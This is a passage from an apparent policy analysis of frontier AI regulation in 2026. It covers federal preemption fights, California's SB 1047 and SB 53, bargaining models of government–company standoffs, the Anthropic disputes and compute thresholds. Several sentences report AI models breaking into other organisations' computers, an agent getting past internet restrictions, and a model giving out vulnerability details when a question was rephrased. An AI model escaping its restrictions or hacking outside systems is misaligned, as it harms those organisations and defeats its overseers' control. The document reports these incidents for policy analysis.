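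Trahan said in an interview for *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), "I will preempt, but only if we're setting the strongest possible federal standard." She said preemption without such a standard would amount to a moratorium. Her critics answered that even a good federal standard would stop states from responding to new dangers, and that Congress has been slow to respond to anything in technology.

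Procedure was another obstacle. As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it into eleven bills. The Science Committee cleared bills from the package in July, though Saxena is inconsistent about whether it cleared all eleven or only some. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which the House sent to the Energy and Commerce Committee and, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also to the Science Committee.

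Dividing the draft let the easier parts move first. It probably also made the FRONTIER Act, the most difficult part, harder to pass, because the bill no longer included the research money and worker training that might have attracted votes. Obernolte seems to have seen this problem. He hoped for a hearing in November and said the pieces could be recombined for a floor vote in December.

### How preemption shrank

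Industry's request for a single national rule had already failed twice. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that an attempt to add preemption to the annual defense bill also failed. Each later proposal by Obernolte and Trahan took less power from the states.

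| Proposal | What states would lose |
|---|---|
| Senate moratorium, removed July 2025 | Power to regulate AI for ten years |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on the development of models, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the federal one |

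The last version is called floor preemption because federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed. It meets the main objection of the safety groups and of the state lawmakers who had signed the June letter against a freeze. But it removes most of what industry wanted from the deal, because companies would still have to follow California's rules wherever they were stricter, and a court would presumably have to decide which law was "more protective". Lau and colleagues cite a report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him.

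The Trump administration has meanwhile tried to restrain the states without new legislation. In a December 2025 executive order, it set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comment on a policy statement under which federal law could override parts of laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which opposes these moves, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to displace state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

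Pressure can weaken or stop a state AI law without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one while lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were pending. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia wrote a frontier bill much like California's, and a House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate. Four months later, Fiefia beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast. Republican voters evidently didn't punish him for defying the White House on AI, though they may have chosen him for other reasons.

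### Who can stop a bill in 2027

Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so they need four Republican votes. If President Trump vetoes the bill, an override requires two-thirds of the votes in each house. If every member votes, that means 290 representatives and 67 senators, so Democrats would need as many as 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

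| Who | Power over the bill | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | Can veto it and discourage Republicans from supporting it | Rejects new limits; prefers a voluntary accord |
| Senate Republicans | 41 votes can sustain a filibuster | No agreed position on a frontier bill |
| Chair of Energy and Commerce | Can hold a hearing or let the bill wait | Party leaders under pressure over whom to choose |
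| Zoe Lofgren, likely chair of House Science | Has a second claim on the bill | Lists AI among her priorities |
| Hakeem Jeffries, expected House speaker | Decides what reaches the floor; could back a select committee | Had not ruled one out in October |
| Jay Obernolte | Could bring Republican votes and access to Trump | Had not agreed to Trahan's rewrite |

Committee rivalry could delay a friendly majority by months. A select committee on AI could consider the whole subject at once, but existing chairs would lose influence to it, and in November some incoming House chairs were lobbying against the idea. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats were also divided over how best to act fast. Sen. Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee of both houses, lost the contest for party leader on 1 December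 to Chuck Schumer, who had not said which approach he favored.

Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that more than 50 advocacy groups wrote to Schumer and Jeffries two days after the election. They asked for committee chairs who support mandatory rules, refuse to override stronger state laws and take no money from the industry's political action committees. Such groups can't block a bill themselves, but they helped make the June draft politically damaging for Trahan, and they might make a compromise on preemption damaging for a committee chair too.

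The president's veto is a harder problem. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", so Trump might accept some federal duties in exchange for preemption. A floor would not give him preemption, so he is probably least likely to sign the version of the bill that appeals most to Democrats. Obernolte, who chairs the House Republican Policy Committee and whom Trump has endorsed several times, is better placed than most to find terms that both Trump and Democrats would accept. Trahan would lose that help if she went on without him.

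Another route is to attach the safety provisions to a bill the president can't easily veto. In November, members of both parties were trying to add limits on chip exports to the defense bill. But supporters of preemption can use this method too, and had already tried it once.

### The accord as a substitute for law

According to Axios, Trump wrote in mid-September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on the subject. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit notes that nobody can enforce it in court.

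The accord gives opponents of a statute an easy argument, because the companies have already agreed to audits. It could also help supporters. A company that has paid for an outside auditor knows what one costs and, by Fernandez and Rodrik's reasoning, has less to fear from a law that requires one. Which effect is stronger will depend on whether the companies keep their word. If one quietly drops its auditor, Congress will have a simple case for making the promise binding.

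### Two California bills, one governor

California offers close to a controlled comparison, because Senator Scott Wiener wrote two frontier AI bills and Governor Gavin Newsom decided on both. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later.

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic dangers, keep the ability to shut them down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a disaster. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. After winning amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Many start-up founders also objected, although hardly any could have afforded to train a model expensive enough to be covered. Some feared that Meta would stop releasing the free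 models they built on, and others feared that the cost threshold would fall. These founders resembled the 60 uncertain companies in the voting example.

In his veto message, Newsom wrote that the bill judged models by their cost and size instead of by how risky their uses were. SB 53 followed much of the expert report he requested the same month, and left out the vetoed bill's audits, shutdown requirement and liability for disasters. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature's final vote.

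The second bill's weaker content is the most obvious reason for the different result, but other things had changed too. Newsom had commissioned the advice himself, so he could sign the bill without admitting that his veto had been a mistake. The Senate had just voted down the moratorium on state laws, which weakened the argument that California should leave the matter to Washington. Two bills are too few to tell how much each of these mattered. A legislator facing a single hostile decision-maker might still copy the method and ask him what evidence would satisfy him before drafting the next version.

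Past opposition is also a poor guide to future votes. Eight California Democrats in Congress, including Lofgren, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters, asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. Two years later, Peters co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, and Khanna co-sponsored a bill to ban superintelligence, which goes far beyond SB 1047. Wiener has won a seat in the House, where he plans to seek federal safety requirements with independent checks and fines (Crowell & Moring summarise his agenda).

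### A British bill without an opponent strong enough to stop it

Before the 2024 British election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. It won a majority so large that the opposition parties could not have defeated a bill to introduce them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) found that the government had yet to keep the promise a year later, and the government's AI update of September 2026 still listed no such bill.

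The obstacles were inside the government. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying the bill partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. Later that year they considered a broader bill that would also settle how AI companies may use copyrighted work, which would have drawn musicians, publishers and film studios into a dispute about safety. Obernolte and Trahan divided their draft to avoid a similar problem. In a parliamentary system with a secure majority, a supporter of regulation should therefore worry less about votes than about whether any minister wants to spend time on the bill.

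### What the public supports

A 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. So a Republican legislator who votes for a frontier AI bill is unlikely to be far out of line with Republican voters. But the question didn't mention any particular rule or what it might cost.

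Two polls on SB 1047 show how much wording can matter. In August 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, told Californians that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. About 65% supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told respondents that it would create a new state agency, expose small start-ups to fines of tens of millions of dollars and perhaps drive jobs out of the state. In that poll, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it.

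The Chamber's question was more misleading, because the bill could have applied to very few small start-ups. The other poll's question left out any argument against the bill. Most people had probably never heard of SB 1047 before a pollster described it, so the results measure reactions to those descriptions. They still give a fair idea of what an advertising campaign for or against the bill could achieve. The midterm exit poll shows that people care about the subject, but it doesn't show which law they want.

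### Divisions inside the companies

A company's official position may hide considerable disagreement among its staff. In 2024, while OpenAI, Google and Meta were opposing SB 1047, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking Newsom to approve it. In June of that year, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a right to warn the public about dangers. A few weeks earlier, Vox had revealed that OpenAI made departing employees choose between signing a promise not to criticise it and risking the loss of their shares. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report.

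Some employees have given up money to speak. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose resignation and warning added to the alarm in September 2026, left before his shares vested, according to NDTV. This is good evidence that he believes what he said, though it doesn't show that he is right. In October, recently departed employees were among the witnesses at a New York City Council hearing on AI risk. Such people can tell legislators what the company knew about a danger and what it did, which legislators can't learn from an official spokesman.

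Legal protection makes more of this testimony possible. California's SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain employees who report catastrophic dangers and requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for reports. The protection mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage those dangers, so an engineer on another team would have weaker protection. Fiefia's Utah bill would have let whistleblowers sue.

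Executives have also changed what they ask for. OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September 2026. Three days later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, so the industry has no single position that a legislator could accept or reject.

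### Money beside the statements

Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes strict state AI laws, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a rival group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

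Trade associations also lobby against individual bills. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members are technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it. The association's economist estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that this figure depends on the association's own assumptions, and that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

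### Two readings of industry support

Companies that ask for regulation may sincerely fear what they are building. They may also want weak national rules that displace stronger state ones and burden their competitors more than themselves. OpenAI is the most useful example because it has published detailed demands. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks for binding federal duties, including annual audits, and for preemption of state laws on the same risks. OpenAI doesn't want the government to be able to block a release.

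The evidence that such rules are meant to burden rivals is only modest. A fixed cost does take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take 1% of the revenue of a developer earning $500 million and 0.01% of the revenue of one earning $50 billion. But OpenAI wants Congress to build on state laws that exempt developers with revenue below $500 million from the heaviest duties, and the government tests it proposes would apply to the most capable models, including its own.

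There is better evidence that OpenAI wants uniform and limited rules. Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. The next year OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which required no license, and it now rejects any federal power to refuse approval. Its case for preemption is also weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general. States enacted 131 AI laws in 2025 by the trade association's count, but OpenAI itself says the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois share common requirements. The company might reasonably fear that the states will diverge later, but they haven't diverged much yet.

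None of this proves that OpenAI's concern is insincere, since people can fear a technology and still prefer rules that suit their company. OpenAI said in 2024 that frontier rules should be federal, and it has since asked for federal rules, so it has at least been consistent. Brockman's donations are his own and may not reflect his colleagues' views. Anthropic's record fits sincere concern better because it has spent money on candidates who would regulate it, but a company that markets itself as careful also gains when customers and lawmakers worry about safety.

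A legislator can learn more from how companies respond to a specific text than from their general statements. Trahan's floor is a good test. A company mainly concerned about catastrophe should be able to accept a federal minimum even if California goes further, so heavy lobbying against it would suggest that the company cares more about uniformity than safety. The test is imperfect because a careful company might honestly object to answering to several different auditors, and it can't begin until Trahan releases the full text.

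## Weighing bargaining power and the cost of a standoff

A company that fails to stop a law can still refuse its terms, and a government can then use other powers against the company. In a standoff, each side rejects the other's terms and endures the consequences until one yields. The US government had two standoffs with Anthropic in 2026, one that lasted 18 days and another that was still in the courts in late November.

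### What each side can do without a deal

Bargaining power comes from being able to turn down the other side's terms, which a company can do if it would lose little by leaving the country, and a government can do if it can buy the same service elsewhere.

Delay has a mixed effect on governments' power over frontier AI developers, whereas Collingridge's account of the car might suggest that governments only lose power as a technology spreads.

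| Means | Held by | What delay does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the market | State | Strengthens it, since a ban costs the company more sales, but a ban also hurts more customers |
| Government contracts | State | Weakens it as the company's other revenue grows |
| Control of chips and exports | State | Weakens it if other countries learn to make advanced chips |
| Energy and building permits | State | Weakens it at each site once the data center is running |
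| Liability for harm | State, through its courts | Strengthens it as more people use the models |
| Withdrawing a product | Company | Strengthens it as users come to depend on the product, unless rivals offer a substitute |
| Relocating | Company | Weakens it as the company builds data centers it can't move |
| Government dependence on its models | Company | Strengthens it, unless officials keep other suppliers |
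| Jobs | Company | Strengthens it as other firms build their work around AI |
| Promised investment | Company | Weakens it once the money is spent |

The value of market access can change quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). A month without any sales would therefore have cost it about $0.75 billion in December and $3.9 billion in May. Futurum warns that Anthropic's accounting makes its revenue look larger than that of companies that report net figures. A government that waits can threaten a larger loss, but it will also be more reluctant to carry out the threat, because more customers would lose services they want.

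Public contracts have lost most of their leverage over a company growing as fast as Anthropic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. The Pentagon contract it signed in 2025 was worth $200 million, a little more than one day's revenue at that rate.

Anthropic could also survive a long dispute. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) says the company's prospectus reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. But thezvi explains that most of this loss came from revaluing notes as the company's shares rose, and that its cash flow was positive. He puts its cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. If those payments fell due evenly over ten years, which is only a guess, the cash would cover about 20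 months of them without any revenue. The company then raised $81.3 billion in its November share sale, enough for another 12 months.

A shorter interruption would still hurt, because Anthropic would have to keep paying its infrastructure bills if a government stopped sales. The company told investors that its revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed (summarised in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). Its agreements with SpaceXAI alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered.

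Control over permits and chips gives governments a different kind of power, because it affects what a company can build next. Anthropic named organised opposition to data centers as a threat to its supply of computing power, and said its remaining sites might not make up for the loss of a large one, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. Anthropic also depends on chips made in Taiwan. A developer that moved its headquarters abroad would still need the same chips and large amounts of electricity, and most of its existing data centers would stay where they were. A threat to build the next data center abroad is therefore more believable than a threat to move the whole company.

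Governments may also be less dependent on any one developer than they seem. By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, about three months after excluding the company (Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*). Nobody outside the department has checked the figure, and the easiest work presumably moved first. But the Pentagon could switch only because other developers were willing to supply it. If a law bound every frontier developer and they all refused, the government would have no substitute. Delay therefore probably weakens a government's position against the industry more than against any single company.

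Jobs matter less in a direct dispute than the sums invested might suggest. Developers employ thousands of people, few for companies with their revenue, and a finished data center needs only a small staff. The larger risk is to workers at other firms whose tools would stop working.

### A war of attrition

Economists use a model called the war of attrition to study how long a standoff lasts. Suppose a government and a company each want a prize worth *V*, such as having a disputed rule written their way, and each loses *c* for every month that neither yields. A side that holds out for another month loses *c* but gains some chance that the other will yield.

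In the symmetric equilibrium, each side yields at a rate of *c*/*V* a month. The expected monthly gain from waiting, (*c*/*V*) × *V*, then equals the monthly cost, *c*, so neither side can do better by changing its plan. The standoff ends when either side yields, which happens at a combined rate of 2*c*/*V* a month, so it lasts *V*/(2*c*) months on average.

With *V* at 12 and *c* at 1, each side has about an 8% chance of yielding in a given month, and the average standoff lasts six months. There is a 37% chance that it lasts more than six months and a 14% chance that it lasts more than a year. Over six months, the two sides lose a total of 12, which equals the value of the prize. If the monthly cost tripled, the average standoff would last only two months, but the expected total loss would still be 12.

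When delay hurts one side more and both sides know it, the calculation oddly makes that side more likely to win. Suppose the company loses 2 a month from delay and the government loses 1. To keep the company indifferent between waiting and yielding, the government has to yield at twice the company's rate, so the company would win two times out of three.

### When neither side knows the other's costs

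In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (1989; final version 1991), Alesina and Drazen removed this oddity by making each side's losses private. They wanted to know why countries let budget deficits and inflation run on for years when everyone agrees that taxes must rise. In their model, two groups each try to make the other pay most of the new taxes. Inflation hurts one group more than the other, but each knows only its own loss.

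A group with the highest possible loss yields immediately. As time passes, each remaining group learns that its opponent isn't one of the most vulnerable, and so becomes less hopeful. It gives up when what it would lose by waiting a little longer equals the chance that its opponent yields in that time, multiplied by what it would gain from that.

This can be worked out for the example above. Keep the prize at 12, and suppose each side knows only that the other's monthly cost is between 0.5 and 1.5, with every value equally likely. A side then holds out for a time that depends on its own cost:

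| Own cost per month | Yields after |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | No delay |
| 1.25 | 2.5 months |
| 1 | 7 months |
| 0.75 | Almost 17 months |

Now the side that suffers more yields first, as most people would expect. If both sides knew from the start which one that was, that side would yield at once, so companies have a reason to hide how much a ban would hurt them. Anthropic revealed some of this when it published its accounts for investors.

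Alesina and Drazen also found that groups fight longer when the final burden is more unequal, and settle immediately when they would share it equally. A regulator whose terms place only a small burden on a company should therefore expect a shorter dispute. They also note that a plan can succeed after a similar one has failed. The French programme that ended the inflation of the 1920s resembled one that had failed two years earlier, but by the second attempt the opposing groups had lost enough by holding out to accept the terms.

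### Whether a crisis helps

In the example, tripling the monthly cost made the standoff shorter without changing the total loss. Drazen and Grilli (1990), in *The Benefits of Crises for Economic Reforms*, found a related result for inflation. Very high inflation can leave a country better off because it pushes the groups to settle. Measures that make inflation easier to live with, such as linking wages to prices, delay the reform and bring no expected benefit to society as a whole.

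The evidence is divided on whether crises speed up reform. *Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006) found, in a large sample of countries, that governments were more likely to bring deficits and inflation under control during a crisis. They were also more likely to do so when newly elected, or when they had a large majority and faced few constraints. *Policies in Hard Times* (Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues, 2021) found that, if anything, reform slowed after financial crises.

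The first study measured whether governments ended the budget deficits and inflation that were causing the pain, while the second measured whether they opened up trade, farming and other markets. A crisis seems most likely to help bring about a reform when the reform would stop the losses people are suffering.

By that standard, the attack on Hugging Face created little pressure for legislation, because neither OpenAI nor Congress lost much from each additional week without a law.

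### Two disputes with one company

The Pentagon wanted the armed forces to be able to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that they would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Talks failed in February 2026. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally excluded the company as a supply-chain risk, which also barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

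Hegseth relied on two separate laws, and the courts ruled differently on each. In August a federal judge in California found that the department had broken one of the laws and had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the second court didn't require a bad motive. Claude had refused some researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic had objected to a possible operation, which was enough for the department to reasonably fear a refusal during combat. The dissenting judge thought the law was not meant for "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions",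 as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive.

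The other standoff began on 12 June, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company took both offline. Roytburg writes that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had reportedly shown the White House how to get information about software vulnerabilities from Fable by rephrasing a question. Anthropic called the flaws minor and said rival models could find them too.

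The government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again from late June and lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with officials on the release of future models, and report malicious activity (The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* adds that the department kept the right to bring back the licences if Anthropic broke its promises.

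The war of attrition model correctly predicts that the export control dispute would be shorter than the Pentagon dispute. The export controls took Anthropic's newest products away from all its customers while it was preparing to sell shares, and the terms for restoring access were mild. Waiting did the company a lot of harm and it had little to gain by holding out, so the dispute should have been short. In the Pentagon case, the contract was tiny compared with Anthropic's revenue and the department had other suppliers, but both sides cared a great deal about the principle. If Anthropic had conceded, it would have given up limits it had defended in public. If the Pentagon had conceded, it might have encouraged other suppliers to set their own limits.

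The exclusion still cost Anthropic more than the contract. The company says it lost billions of dollars in business, although no court has confirmed the amount (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, 2026). Anthropic grew rapidly that spring, which suggests it could afford to keep fighting. That growth doesn't disprove the claimed losses, since the company might have grown even faster without the exclusion.

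The lawsuits also gave each side a reason to wait that the simple model leaves out. A party that expects to win in court can hold out even if it thinks its opponent will never yield.

The export controls also affected another developer. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at the government's request. Sam Altman complained about officials choosing the company's customers, but OpenAI complied. If a government prevails in one standoff, other developers may comply without another.

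### Earlier standoffs

Other technology disputes have lasted anywhere from a few days to several years.

| Dispute | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Australia, February 2021 | 8 days | The government softened its law, and Facebook restored news |
| ChatGPT in Italy, spring 2023 | 4 weeks | OpenAI added privacy notices and age checks, and the regulator let it return |
| Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, in the EU, 2023 | 5 months | Meta launched it without a change in the law |
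| Meta and Canada, from August 2023 | More than 2 years | Meta went on blocking news, and the law stayed in force |
| OpenAI's board and staff, November 2023 | 5 days | Altman returned, and most of the directors left |
| Apple's AI features in the EU, from June 2024 | 9 months | Apple released most of them on its phones without a change in the law |

Australia and Canada both told large platforms to pay publishers for news, and Meta, which owns Facebook, blocked news in each country. Australia's law let a minister decide which platforms it covered. The government agreed to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers in that decision, and Facebook then signed deals. Canada's law left less room for such a bargain. Google settled with the Canadian government for C$100 million a year, but Meta chose to carry no news, which it said made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook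 feeds.

Meta's position in Canada was strong because it could withdraw something its users hardly missed and keep selling advertisements. A frontier developer would lose most of its sales in a country if it withdrew its main model to avoid a disputed rule covering that model. This may be why threats to leave Europe have come to little. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but he took it back within days.

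Companies have more often withheld a single product from Europe for a few months. They lost some early sales, Europeans got the product late, and the EU didn't change the law to end the delay. One exception is Meta, which from 2024 refused to license some of its openly published Llama models to European companies. Even so, these cases suggest that a large market can usually keep its rules if it accepts some delay.

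The dispute inside OpenAI shows that legal authority may give a board little bargaining power. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled the company dismissed Altman, as it was legally entitled to do. But Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to any colleagues who followed him. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon at a valuation of about $86 billion. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, which would have left the directors in control of a company with almost no staff.

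Altman did make concessions, giving up his board seat for some months and accepting an investigation. A regulator is in a stronger position than that board, because employees who move to another American company are still subject to American law. But an agency with few experts of its own would share some of the board's weakness if it relied on the company's staff to carry out its orders.

### What the pauses of 2026 cost

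In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own work after their models broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and according to its report *Path to Astra* (2026), it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. After an agent got past internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

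Neither company published what this cost. Both kept selling existing models, and thezvi puts Anthropic's revenue growth at 45% over the quarter in which it paused. A short halt in training evidently costs far less than a halt in sales, at least at first. Customers also wait longer for better models, and investors lose if a rival gets ahead in the meantime.

The cost to the company depends largely on whether it can use the idle chips for something else. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its computing as "a single, fungible pool" and notes that demand for it has usually exceeded supply. If that holds during a halt, the company could use the chips it had set aside for training to serve more customers. But Anthropic warned investors that it might be left with infrastructure that didn't suit its needs. If a halt left half of a $3.1-billion-a-month supply idle for two weeks, the company would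 waste about $700 million.

Longer halts would be more serious. Gan finds in one frontier developer's accounts that at least 73% of its computing spending goes to something other than serving paying customers. Most of that money is an investment in future models, which a halt of many months would put at risk.

Safety work also suffered. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities because badly configured tests had led to the break-ins. This was prudent, but outsiders learned less about the models for a while. A government that orders a halt should therefore say which tests may continue.

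These pauses are weak evidence about a government-imposed halt because the companies chose what to stop and could restart when they liked. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused at about the same time, which reduced each one's fear of losing ground to the other. According to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus indicates that the company won't slow its general pace of development unless the industry does so together. Halting every leading developer would mainly delay them, whereas a company halted alone would also lose customers.

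### When other people bear the loss

The simple model includes only the two opponents' losses. Suppose that in the example the public loses 5 a month while each side loses 1. The standoff still lasts six months on average, so the public loses an average of 30 in a fight over a prize worth 12. If each side can shift half of its losses to customers or taxpayers, the average standoff doubles to twelve months.

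Meta's news block in Canada fits this description. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that a year into the block, news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram. Thousands of people who fled wildfires in August 2023 couldn't share news reports on either site. Meta and the government both lost some goodwill, but not enough to make either of them yield.

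Both Anthropic disputes also hurt outsiders. Many companies used Fable and Mythos to find flaws in their own software, and Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security firm Veracode, told Roytburg that taking the models offline hurt defenders as well as attackers. In the Pentagon case, 17 former national security officials argued that the exclusion would discourage other developers from setting limits on how the government uses their models. They also thought the government could lose access to Mythos, whose cybersecurity abilities still interested the Pentagon (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The signatories included senior officials from earlier Democratic administrations, so they were not neutral, but the first risk doesn't depend on who raised it.

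Departments within a government can also take different positions. The Commerce Department settled with Anthropic in June while the Pentagon was still fighting the company. A company can look for a friendlier department, but it can't be sure that a settlement with one will bind the others.

If the disputed model is dangerous, the public may suffer harm far greater than lost sales or slower software. Whether the model stays on sale during the dispute then matters more than who eventually wins. The company can wait while the model is on sale, but the public bears the risk. Taking the model offline gives the company a strong reason to settle, though the public loses the model's benefits in the meantime.

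A legislature can decide in advance, in the law itself, whether a model stays available while the company appeals. Keeping it offline is easier to justify when the feared harm would be irreversible, but officials then lose little by delaying and might have little reason to hurry or to explain themselves. Wysopal complained that there was nothing "open and public" about how the government had judged Fable. A short deadline for officials to publish their reasons, with a quick court hearing, would put some of the burden of delay on them too.

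## Writing a trigger based on size or capability

A legislature has to decide which companies its law covers before it can decide what should trigger stricter duties. Companies need to know early whether they are covered, ideally before they train a model, so lawmakers have mostly relied on measures of size. But size doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous a model is. A law may therefore also need a capability threshold, so that some duties start only when tests show that a model has a particular ability.

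### Training compute as a first filter

The EU and the American states both use training compute as a trigger, but in different ways. Under the EU's AI Act, the legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is only presumed to have them, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-generating model, even though training it took only 10²⁴ FLOP.

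The laws in California, New York and Illinois set a hard threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer whose models all stay below it has no duties, however capable the models are. A developer with a model above it has the full set of duties only if its revenue exceeds $500 million. This is more predictable than the EU's approach, but officials can't extend the laws to a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous.

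Compute has advantages as a filter. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues note that a developer can estimate it before building the model, that good methods exist for measuring it, and that data center operators may be able to check the figure. They still advise against using compute alone. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would make compute the main threshold because tests can't cover every risk an advanced system might pose. That is a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but measuring compute doesn't reveal the untested risks either.

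A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated quickly. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a threshold that only the largest model reaches today would in two years also cover models trained with one-sixteenth of the compute of the largest model at that time. The European Commission can update the EU's threshold without new legislation. In California, a state department will recommend changes each year, but the legislature has to make them.

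### Gains that a compute test misses

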